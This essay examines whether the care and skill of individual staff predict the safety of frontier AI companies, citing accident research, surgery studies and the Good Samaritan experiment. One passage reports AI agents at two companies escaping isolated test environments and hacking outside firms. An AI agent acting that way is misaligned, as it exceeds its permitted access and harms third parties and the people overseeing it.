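# Does the Judgment of Individual Staff Predict Whether an AI Organisation Is Safe?

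## The claim that conscientious staff make AI safe

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies train a model on very large amounts of text and other data, train it further to follow instructions and finish tasks, test it, and release it to customers. Many of these models now work as agents, carrying out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision, both inside and outside the company.

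Staff make decisions that affect safety at each stage. In training, researchers choose which behaviour to reward, and executives choose when to start the next large run. In testing, staff choose which dangers to look for and how strictly to isolate the test environment from the internet. Staff then decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. For example, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). When a monitoring program flags an odd action, or an engineer reads a log that looks wrong, someone must choose whether to look further, stop the system or carry on.

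A single engineer makes some of these choices in an afternoon, while others involve many people before a chief executive or a board decides. All of them leave room for individual judgment, which means what a staff member notices, concludes and decides to do about a hazard, rather than what a rule requires. For example, an engineer uses judgment when they complete a required checklist, still think something is off and keep looking.

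Because so much depends on the choices of individual staff, it is natural to think that a company that hires conscientious people will therefore build and run safe systems. Psychologists use "conscientiousness" for the personality trait of being careful, dutiful and self-disciplined, which they measure with questionnaires or ratings. In arguments about AI companies, people use the word more loosely, usually to include a sincere worry about what AI might do.

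### Three versions of the claim

The most modest version of the claim is that conscientious staff are necessary. Rules work only if people apply them in good faith, and staff who do not care about safety can treat an audit as mere paperwork. New technology also creates hazards that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, which someone has to notice unprompted. To refute this version, a critic would need to find a company with careless staff and a good safety record that was not just luck.

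A bolder version of the claim is that, of two companies alike in every other way, the one with more conscientious staff should have fewer accidents. This is a statistical claim, so testing it requires comparisons between companies. The size of the effect matters as much as its existence, because a real effect could still be too small to make much practical difference.

The strongest version of the claim is that conscientious staff are enough to make an AI organisation safe, whatever its reporting lines, deadlines or ownership. One well-documented case of careful people building or running something harmful refutes it.

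In ordinary argument, people switch between the three versions of the claim. They defend the modest version, which few would dispute, and then draw a conclusion that only the boldest version would support, such as that a company with good people needs no outside inspection.

### Who has relied on it

The idea is older than Anthropic. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, written when OpenAI was known for GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, traced all three leading AI companies back to people who worried about AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had talked of pausing to study the systems closely as superintelligence drew near. The essay suggests, labelling this as speculation, that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place under safety-conscious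 leaders, who could take their time over checks because they would have no competitors. OpenAI's founders spoke of the same dangers, but they probably set off a race by founding a second company.

Anthropic is the clearest case. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early hires came from the AI safety community. Many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning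 to work out how to do the most good.

*一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙, is a Chinese-language retelling of reporting by Kevin Roose of The Atlantic, who interviewed more than 150 people. According to this account, Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, kept a record of occasions on which he believed Altman had misled him. During the private trial of GPT-3, for example, Amodei asked for the list of approved customers, received one, and later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. The account is second-hand and leans towards Amodei's side, but it shows that they quarrelled mainly over who could be trusted to decide, and much less over technical questions about how to make a model safe.

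Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the company's founding idea as the belief that the world would be better off if the people developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) "deeply understood its risks, and were willing to take costly action" to avoid them. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic staff and leaders, and joined largely for that reason.

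It would be unfair to attribute to Anthropic's founders the strongest version of the claim, that the character of staff is enough to make AI safe. In a funding announcement that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Anthropic's president spoke of making sure the company had the right "culture and governance", so she was not counting on character alone. The company's founding is also evidence against the strongest version, though its admirers tend to overlook this. The seven founders had been careful staff at OpenAI, at least one of them in a very senior post, and they concluded that employing careful people was not enough. They wanted a company that such people controlled.

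### Who rejects it

Former staff are among those who reject the claim. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 and said AI companies were racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. In November, Coxon spoke to more than a hundred protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters.

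Zarkesh offers a fuller argument against the claim, while granting that the staff are good. An employee who sincerely believes that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do right by the world has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and so a reason to give up a safety principle when keeping it would make the company fall behind. Zarkesh came to think that the bar for any decision that risked falling behind was disturbingly high. Colleagues who were clever, kind and of much the same opinion made this bias towards staying ahead harder to see, and Zarkesh reports not grasping its extent until after leaving. If this is right, caring about the world does not reliably make people more cautious, and can lead them to go faster with a clear conscience.

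One former employee's letter cannot establish how decisions at Anthropic came about, and Zarkesh also credits the company with costly ones. It brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run, and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Someone who thinks good staff improve the odds could cite those decisions, and the November pause on releases, as evidence. But outsiders cannot tell whether staff character, public pressure, or a chief executive's calculation produced them.

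Another objection is that careful people who found a new company add a competitor. Reuters, in *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), suggested that the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Anthropic's systems could therefore be safer than its rivals' while its existence left everyone with less time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten set out the old reply that if the companies most capable of shame slowed down, the lead would pass to companies that care less. Both points can be true, and neither settles whether conscientious staff make a given company's systems safe.

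The most public rejection came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, in the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories charge that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first", that it uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, and that it has quietly weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that serve itself. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the effort, announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarised the supporting charges, including that in February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the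 center's newsletter.

The signatories are an odd mix, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who works on AI risk, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They could hardly agree on what a safe AI company would look like, but they share a distrust of a certain kind of reasoning. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger to Constantin as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is close to Zarkesh's worry, and neither problem requires bad people.

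The statement does not deny that Anthropic's staff are conscientious. It disputes the strongest version of the claim, but not the modest one. In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development can also succeed commercially, and that it remains true to that vision. This response is about strategy and, like the statement, does not rest on the character of the staff.

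### What "good people" runs together

The phrase "good people" causes some of the confusion because it covers at least four qualities. Care is wanting to avoid harm, including harm to strangers and harm that may be years away. Competence is the knowledge and skill to recognise a hazard, which can be very specialised in AI. For example, a kind person who has never configured a network may not see that a test machine can reach the internet. Courage is the willingness to speak or act even when it means losing a friendship or a promotion, or missing a deadline that colleagues have worked towards for months. Authority is the power to make the decision or to stop it.

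In practice, conscientious staff can easily lack the power to decide what their organisation does. Coxon showed care and public courage, but a researcher who resigns gives up whatever influence the job carried. Amodei was senior at OpenAI and said plainly what he thought, but other people still made the final decisions.

Authority differs from care, competence and courage because new employees do not bring it to the job. The organisation grants it and can take it away. Interviews can look for the other three, though perhaps only for some signs of courage. A company could therefore hire people who do well in any interview and still leave them with no means of stopping anything.

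### Process, governance and safety outcomes

Individual staff work within an organisation's process and governance. Process means the procedures, written or habitual, that staff follow to do and check their work, report concerns to their superiors, and halt work. An example is a rule that two engineers must review a test environment before an agent runs in it. Governance means who has the power to decide, block or overrule, and to whom those people answer. It includes, for example, whether the head of safety can stop a launch that the chief executive wants.

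The split at OpenAI is a good example of the latter. OpenAI's charter contained a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safer project that was close to general intelligence. According to 龙, while OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei fought to keep this promise, which would bind whoever was in charge. He also insisted that Microsoft have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, since an acquisition was the most likely way to keep the promise.

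*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about Anthropic. It argues that the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to appoint directors, are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and that fundraising and competition drive practical decisions more than formal safeguards do. The post was written by a declared critic, but it is at least right to focus on governance and commercial pressure. If its account is correct, better hiring would not fix the problem.

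A safety outcome is harm that occurred or that somebody averted, including accidents, near misses and unauthorised actions by AI systems. Statements and policies are not safety outcomes. A policy is a promise about future conduct, and the company that made it can usually amend it. People are tempted to judge companies by statements and policies because anyone can read them, while most of what goes wrong inside a company is not made public. Anthropic's promises changed as soon as it dropped its pause commitment, but whether anybody became less safe depends on what the company did afterwards.

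A company's reputation is an even worse guide to its safety. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had both reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into outside companies. Anthropic was known for caution, and seven people had left OpenAI over its supposed lack of caution, yet the same type of incident occurred at both. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group that studies AI's effects on society, makes a similar criticism in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, arguing that Anthropic's attention to future catastrophe led it to neglect present harm. People have misused its chatbot, Claude, for fraud and attempts to write malware, and cybersecurity researchers report that somebody recently used it to steal Mexican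 government data.

These cases show that harm can occur at a company with a reputation for care. They do not show whether Anthropic is more or less dangerous than its rivals. That comparison would require rates, such as incidents per million hours of agent work, and comparable reporting by every company. Otherwise, a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them may appear worse than one that does neither. The same standard applies to the November statement. Its signatories point mostly to the company's aims, branding and pledges, which may be good grounds for distrust but do not measure how much harm the company has done.

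### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the claim that good staff lead to safe systems turns out to rest on five premises.

1. A company can select careful people.
2. Those people notice the hazard.
3. They speak up or act.
4. Their view changes the decision.
5. The changed decision changes the outcome.

Each can fail for its own reasons. Selection is easier for a small group of like-minded researchers than for a large employer. Nolan's sources, three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-minded culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. Noticing a problem depends on competence and on whether the evidence reaches the person who would understand it. Speaking depends on courage and on the consequences of speaking up. The Effective Altruism Forum post reports that Anthropic's severance agreements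 once contained concealed non-disparagement clauses, and that the company backed down only after the public had criticised OpenAI for something similar. Changing the decision takes authority, or influence over someone who has it. Even a changed decision may come too late or call for a fix that does not work.

According to 龙's account, OpenAI badly needed money in 2017, and two of its leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked out a plan to auction rights to its future technology among governments. Amodei was appalled, and in December he wrote to them and other executives that the plan would make an arms race worse. OpenAI has since told The Atlantic that it briefly considered becoming an international project and never considered selling general intelligence to any country. Nothing came of the plan, as Amodei had wanted, but 龙 attributes this to the arrival of money from Microsoft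 rather than to his objection. Anyone who looked only at the result would have credited staff judgment with a success that it may not have produced.

The weakest premise matters so much because the chance that staff judgment averts the harm is the product of five probabilities, one for each premise. Each is the chance that the premise holds in a given case if all the earlier ones have held. The figures below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

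| Case | Select | Notice | Speak or act | Change decision | Change outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every premise fairly strong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Objections rarely change decisions | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Flawless staff, objections rarely change decisions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Flawless staff, objections usually change decisions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

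Even when every premise is fairly strong, staff objections avert the harm only about 33% of the time. If the chance that an objection changes the decision falls from 80% to 10%, they avert it about 4% of the time. Hiring only people who are careful, spot every hazard and always speak up would raise that to just 8%. Keeping the ordinary staff but restoring the chance that an objection changes the decision to 80% would raise it to 33%.

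A company needs only one employee to raise the alarm, so having more people who could do so helps, but it helps little if objections rarely change decisions. Suppose three people can each catch the hazard independently. With the figures above, each has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, of being careful, noticing and speaking, so the chance that at least one of them does all three is about 0.88. If objections usually change decisions, this raises the product from 0.33 to about 0.57. If they rarely do, and a second or third objector adds nothing, the product is about 0.07, and adding more colleagues cannot raise it above 0.08.

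Both assumptions in that reply are open to question. One may overstate how much numbers help, and the other may understate it. Zarkesh found that colleagues who share a background and beliefs tend to miss the same things, so three of them may be little more likely than one to notice a problem. But a manager who would overrule one worried engineer may hesitate to overrule fifty, in which case numbers do raise the chance that an objection changes the decision.

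A low product also does not mean that disaster is likely, because an automatic monitor, a customer's complaint or luck may avert the harm when staff judgment has not. The arithmetic does not show that the decision is the weak point, either. If the 0.1 were under "notice" instead, the product would still be 0.04, but the remedy would be training, better tools or different hires. Only evidence about real organisations can settle which premise is the weak one and whether it is the same at every company.

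## How well personal traits and skill predict safety in other work

AI companies are few and young, and they do not publish personality scores for their staff, so outsiders cannot check whether companies with more careful employees have fewer accidents. Researchers have looked for such links in factories, mines, hospitals and power plants for more than a century. Their findings are relevant to the first two premises of the argument, that a company can select careful people and that those people notice hazards.

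### Accident proneness

In almost any workplace, a few people have several accidents while most have none. This pattern may seem to show that those few are careless by nature, a supposed trait called accident proneness. If the trait exists and employers can spot it, they could make work safer through hiring alone.

In a 1919 British report, *The incidence of industrial accidents upon individuals*, Greenwood and Woods studied repeated accidents among factory workers. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) calculated how many repeated accidents chance alone would produce. If every woman in a shell factory faced the same risk, some would still have two or three accidents by chance. If the women averaged m accidents each, the share who had exactly k would be e^(−m) × m^k / k!, the Poisson distribution.

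Over five weeks, 647 women who worked on six-inch shells had 301 accidents, so m was about 0.47.

| Accidents per woman | Actual number of women | Expected if all had the same risk | Expected if their risks differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

By chance alone, about 53 women would have had two or more accidents, but 68 did. A manager who judged all 68 to be careless would have been badly wrong. However, 26 women had three or more accidents, compared with about eight expected by chance, and more women than expected had none. These numbers fit much better if the women's risks differed from the start.

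Even so, a manager could have gained little by acting on these records. The 68 women had 56% of the accidents, but much of that was due to bad luck, which would not have continued. If risks differed in the way that Greenwood and Yule's model assumes, the same women would have had only about 25% of the accidents in the next five weeks. Replacing them with average workers would then have cut the total by about 15%, but only if the extra risk came from the women and not from their machines.

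Accidents did not cluster among particular workers in every workshop. In one that made shrapnel shells, 58 of 750 workers had two or more accidents, fewer than the about 86 expected by chance.

*Accident proneness, does it exist?* (Visser, Pijl and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 79 articles with data on accident rates and combined results from earlier studies in a meta-analysis. According to *What Influences the Association between Previous and Future Crashes among Cyclists?*, the meta-analysis found that the odds of having repeated injuries are 1.4 times what chance predicts. If chance predicts that 10% of people will have repeated injuries, about 13% do. The shell workers' figure works out at about 1.3.

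Accidents can cluster much more strongly in a whole population. According to *Accidents among adults in Germany*, about 10% of German adults had an accidental injury in a year that needed medical treatment. Of those injured, 27% of the women and 30% of the men had more than one such injury. If everyone had had the same risk, only about 5% of the injured would have had a second injury.

But people's accident risks differ for many reasons besides character. Roofers fall more often than accountants, and in the German survey adults under 30 had more injuries than those aged 30 to 79. The cyclist study notes the objection that earlier research took too little account of such differences. Repeated accidents therefore show that risks differ between people, but not that some people are careless.

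### Conscientiousness and safety climate

To separate character from circumstances, researchers measure each directly and see which goes with fewer accidents. They usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Zero means the trait and accidents have no tendency to rise or fall together, and −1 means accidents fall by the same amount with each equal increase in the trait.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies from settings such as steel mills, hospitals, offshore oil platforms and a nuclear power plant. It compared personal traits with safety climate, the shared perception among staff of what their organisation rewards and expects on safety. Researchers measure safety climate with surveys that ask, for example, whether managers value safety or press people to take shortcuts. They can analyse each person's answers separately or, if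 members of a team or plant largely agree, average the answers into a group score.

The table shows the main results, which Christian and colleagues adjusted for the unreliability of the measures. "Safe behaviour" covers both following safety rules and voluntary acts such as helping colleagues or raising concerns.

| Factor | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries | Data behind the accident figure |
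|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.26 | 4 samples, 852 people |
| Safety knowledge | 0.61 | −0.11 (could be chance) | 3 samples, 461 people |
| Safety climate, as each person sees it | 0.49 | −0.14 | 27 samples, 27,639 people |
| Safety climate, as a group shares it | 0.51 | −0.39 | 13 samples, 421 groups |

With a correlation of −0.26, the more conscientious of two randomly chosen workers would have the better accident record about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. With a correlation of −0.14, this would happen about 54 times. With a correlation of −0.39, the group with the better climate would have the better record about 63 times. These figures are only rough for accidents because they assume that scores follow a bell curve, and many workers never have an accident.

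A prediction that is right 58% of the time would be useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, but it is a poor reason to trust any particular person, or to drop a safety check because the person doing the work is careful.

The correlation of 0.26 for conscientiousness is respectable, because luck plays such a large part in accidents that no trait could predict them very well over a short period. On Greenwood and Yule's model, even the shell workers' exact risks would have had a correlation of only about 0.57 with their accidents over the five weeks.

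However, the evidence behind the −0.26 estimate is thin. One of the four samples consisted of college students. In all four, people rated their own character and reported their own accidents, so anyone who wanted to seem careful could have adjusted both answers. Christian and colleagues also counted measures of absent-mindedness as low conscientiousness, so part of the result may reflect attention rather than a sense of duty. They expected conscientiousness to reduce accidents by making people behave more safely, which should make its link with accidents weaker than its link with behaviour. The estimated link with accidents was instead stronger, though with so few people this may be chance.

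The group figure for climate, −0.39, is the largest in the table's accident column, but comparing it with the figures for character understates how much character matters. One worker's accident record is mostly luck, whereas much of the luck cancels out over a whole group, so any real cause shows up more clearly. When researchers compared individuals, conscientiousness predicted accidents better (−0.26) than the climate each person perceived (−0.14).

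Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis Of Personality And Workplace Safety*, found that perceptions of climate accounted for most of the explained variation in safety-related behaviour, but personality accounted for some that climate did not. Conscientious people and agreeable people (those who are considerate and cooperative) behaved more safely, while anxious people behaved less safely. Agreeableness mattered most among the traits.

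The link between agreeableness and safety may not carry over to AI companies. An agreeable factory worker keeps walkways clear and wears a helmet when asked. In an AI company, safety may depend on someone telling well-liked colleagues to delay their launch, which an agreeable person may find harder than most people would.

The link between climate and accidents also holds when injuries are counted from records instead of workers' own reports. In the data that Christian and colleagues gathered, group climate correlated at −0.42 with injuries in medical and official records and at −0.21 with injuries that workers reported themselves, although the second figure comes from only two samples. Official records can miss injuries, so a plant where people are afraid to report them may look safer than it is. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit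 which suggested that workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus.

It is also unclear whether a good safety climate prevents accidents or results from having few of them. Most of the studies surveyed staff and counted accidents at about the same time, and people who have seen few injuries may conclude that their managers take safety seriously. Careful people may also help to create a good climate, so climate and character are not strict alternatives. *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) describes climate as a robust predictor of safety outcomes, but researchers know less about what produces it. If hiring produces it, some of the effect that these studies attribute to climate is due to the people hired.

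A more serious gap for AI companies is that all four samples on conscientiousness and accidents compared individuals, and none compared organisations with more and less conscientious staff. The bolder version of the claim, which is about companies, does not follow from a link between individuals. For example, if workers' care prevents only their own injuries, a plant with more careful workers will have fewer cut hands but no fewer explosions.

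### Bad apples, bad cases and bad barrels

Someone who scores highly on a conscientiousness questionnaire can still work diligently at something wrong. Research on unethical decisions at work is closer to what people mean when they say an AI company has good staff.

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical choices. It sorted their possible causes into the person ("bad apples"), the moral issue ("bad cases") and the organisation ("bad barrels"). All three helped to predict what people chose. This suggests that character matters even when the organisation's pressures are known, but that good character alone is not enough.

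The "bad cases" matter here because hiring cannot change them. People are more willing to do something questionable when the harm seems small, unlikely, far off or spread over many strangers, and many of the harms that worry AI researchers look like that to the engineer who has to decide. A small weakness in a test environment, for instance, will probably hurt nobody, and anyone it does hurt will be someone the engineer has never met. A person who would never falsify a colleague's medical record may still let such a weakness pass.

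### Surgical skill

The strongest evidence that individuals matter comes from surgery. *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) studied 20 surgeons in Michigan who perform weight-loss operations. Each surgeon submitted a video of one gastric bypass, an operation that reroutes the digestive system around most of the stomach. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video for technical skill from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8.

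Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with the results of operations on 10,343 patients, adjusting for how ill the patients were. Complications affected 14.5% of patients treated by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those treated by the highest-rated quarter. Death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, respectively. The lowest-rated surgeons also took longer to operate (137 minutes against 98) and had to operate again about twice as often.

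A gap of nine complications per hundred patients is very large, and the method avoids the main weakness of the conscientiousness studies. Other people judged the surgeons without knowing their identities, and the outcomes came from an audited registry. Still, each quarter contained only about five surgeons, and the surgeons chose their own videos. The most skilled surgeons may also have had better teams or hospitals, and the same surgeon can get different results at different hospitals.

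Later work found that the link between skill and complications depends on the operation. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, repeated the exercise with 25 surgeons and an easier operation, which removes part of the stomach. Skill ratings did not track overall complication rates, although top-rated surgeons had fewer patients who bled or needed another operation. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* found that ratings for gastric bypass did not predict complications in the easier operation either, with rates of 5.7%, 6.4% and 5.5% for surgeons with top, middle and bottom ratings. In colon surgery, however, ratings from one operation did track complications across a surgeon's other procedures.

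Skill also mattered less for results that depend on more than the operation itself. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* reports that, a year after gastric bypass, patients of the best surgeons had lost 67.2% of their excess weight and patients of the worst had lost 68.5%. Diet, habits and follow-up care could also have affected weight loss during that year.

The raters judged skill, such as how gently a surgeon handled tissue, rather than conscience. A surgeon may sincerely care about every patient and still operate clumsily. If the same is true in AI, a company that wants fewer accidents might gain more from testing whether engineers can find the flaw in a test environment than from asking how much they care about the future. Skill is also easier to select for, because an employer can watch a candidate do some of the work, whereas any applicant can claim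 to care.

Individual skill also affects outcomes unusually directly in surgery. A surgeon who notices a bleeding vessel can usually clamp it at once. Because the same person notices, decides and acts, little can go wrong between those steps. An engineer at an AI company who notices a hazard may have to persuade several other people before anything changes. The surgical results are therefore good evidence that the second premise can hold, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a company will act on what its staff notice.

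### When everyone hired is careful

When people in a group differ little in some quality, that quality explains little about other differences between them, a problem statisticians call "range restriction". Height helps in basketball, but it is a much weaker guide to who plays best among professional players, nearly all of whom are very tall. Likewise, if an AI company hires only careful people, differences in care will explain little about which of its staff make mistakes.

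A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If the company selects on one trait alone and the relationship is otherwise the same throughout the range, the correlation among those hired is ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²), where r is the correlation among people in general and u is the spread of the trait among those hired as a fraction of its spread in general. For example, if conscientiousness correlates with accidents at 0.26 in general (ignoring the sign) and hiring halves the spread, the correlation among staff falls to about 0.13. If hiring leaves only a quarter of the spread, the correlation falls to about 0.07, and a bet that the more conscientious of two employees will have fewer accidents wins only 52 times in 100.

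Even so, accidents might well rise if the company began to hire careless people, just as a basketball team would suffer if it recruited without regard to height. Range restriction is therefore compatible with the claim that conscientious staff are necessary, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to explain by its staff why one AI company is safer than another. If the leading companies all recruit from similar groups of able and worried researchers, differences in staff probably don't explain any large difference in their safety.

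The published correlations may understate how much conscientiousness matters among people in general. Employers had already hired most of the workers in the studies that Christian and colleagues combined, and had presumably turned away or dismissed some of the least reliable. Differences in care may also matter more at Anthropic now than in 2021, because its early staff came largely from one community and its workforce of more than 5,000 probably varies more.

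Outcomes can have a restricted range too. Varban and colleagues noted that severe complications were extremely rare for all their surgeons, which leaves little variation for skill to explain. Catastrophes at AI companies would be rarer still. Suppose one company can expect a disaster every 20 years and another every 100. The first has about a 78% chance of getting through five years without one, and the second about 95%. If both did, an outsider could hardly tell from their records which company was five times as dangerous.

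### Few injuries do not mean a safe plant

Because disasters are rare, organisations tend to track events that happen often enough to count. In industry these are usually personal injuries such as falls, burns and cut hands. Most of the accidents in the studies above are of this kind, and a good record on them can be badly misleading about the risk of disaster.

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that helps to make petrol. They overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, injuring about 180 people and killing 15 contractors working in or near temporary trailers close to the unit.

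BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had put much effort into personal safety and had reduced injury rates, but had wrongly taken this improvement as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases, which engineers call process safety.

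The two kinds of safety depend on different things. A worker can avoid many injuries by wearing gloves, holding the handrail and paying attention. Preventing an explosion, or limiting the harm from one, requires working instruments, well-maintained valves, sensible start-up procedures and keeping trailers away from hazardous units. Most of these are outside the control of the person who might get hurt, and a faulty instrument can mislead even the most conscientious operators.

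AI companies have their own versions of the injury rate, such as how often a chatbot gives offensive answers, how often it helps with a forbidden request, or how many staff have completed security training. These numbers are worth improving, and careful staff probably do improve them. But a chatbot that is almost never rude may run on the same model as an agent that can escape a badly isolated test environment, and a drop in rude answers is not evidence that anyone has checked the isolation.

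## How incentives and time pressure change what careful people do

Personality questionnaires measure how careful people are in general. But someone who is careful on a quiet day may be careless just before a launch. If so, a company could choose its staff well and still lose much of the benefit.

Pressure can change what careful people do in at least three ways. They may have no time to look at a hazard, they may gain by ignoring it, or they may look at it, want it to be harmless, and sincerely persuade themselves that it is. A later deadline helps people who are rushed, but not those who gain by staying silent. Neither more time nor different pay will do much for someone who is already convinced the hazard is harmless.

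### Seminary students in a hurry

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes the best-known experiment on hurry, which took place over three days in December 1970. The researchers asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and then walk to the next building to record it. The talk was about either jobs for seminary graduates or the Good Samaritan, the parable in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger after two religious officials have passed him by. On the way, each student came across the researchers' accomplice, a man slumped in a doorway who coughed twice and groaned.

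An assistant gave each student one of three messages at random: that they were already late, that they should go straight over, or that they had a few minutes to spare. The paper gives percentages, and the numbers of students can be calculated from them.

| What the assistant said | Students | Offered some help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Go straight over | 22 | 10 | 45% |
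| Already late | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Several students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Students with that topic did help more often than the others (53% against 29%), but with only 40 students, chance could easily produce such a gap. The students' questionnaire answers about why they were religious had almost no correlation with whether they helped, while being in a hurry had a correlation of −0.37 with helping.

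This experiment is too small to show that character does not matter, although people often cite it as proof that circumstances matter and character does not. A sample of 40 can easily miss a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, which is about the size of the link between conscientiousness and accidents in the previous section. The questionnaires did not measure conscientiousness, and seminary students probably differ less in their concern for others than people in general do. The size of the effect of hurry is also uncertain. If two more of the ten late students had stopped, their figure would have been 30%.

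Afterwards, almost all the students mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but many had not realised this as they walked past. Others arrived looking anxious, and seem to have decided not to stop because the experimenter was relying on them to be on time. Darley and Batson attributed this to "conflict, rather than callousness". An engineer who rushes a safety test because colleagues are waiting to launch is in much the same position. A sense of duty leads people to keep promises to colleagues as well as to help strangers, so a dutiful person may be especially likely to hurry.

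Character did seem to affect how the students helped once they had stopped. Those with firm religious doctrines were more likely to persist with their own plan, such as taking the man for coffee, even after he said he was fine. Darley and Batson suggest that people decide whether to stop too quickly for personality to have much influence, but that it has more influence on how they help. If so, the character of an AI company's staff should matter more in a month-long argument about a release than in a two-minute look at an alert.

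### Bankers and coin tosses

Staff also learn from their company what counts as normal, and this may affect how honest they are at work. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked about half of them seven questions about their jobs, and the rest seven questions about other things, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants were paid only if they reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

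Honest people should win about 50% of tosses. Bankers who had answered questions about topics such as television reported winning 51.6%, which is consistent with honesty. Bankers who had just thought about their jobs reported 58.2%, as if they had lied about one in six of their losing tosses. The same questions had no clear effect on 133 people from other industries. All the bankers could win the same amount, so the study concerns the habits people associate with their work, not the effect of pay.

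Later studies have mostly failed to find the same effect. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the task with 768 bankers in the Middle East and Asia Pacific. The bankers cheated a little, but thinking about work did not make them cheat significantly more. Maurer used the same design in a small sample of German cooperative banks and could not confirm the original result either. Huber and Huber (2020), in *Bad bankers no more*, used a different task and found that 415 finance professionals were more honest when the instructions described a financial decision than when they described an abstract one.

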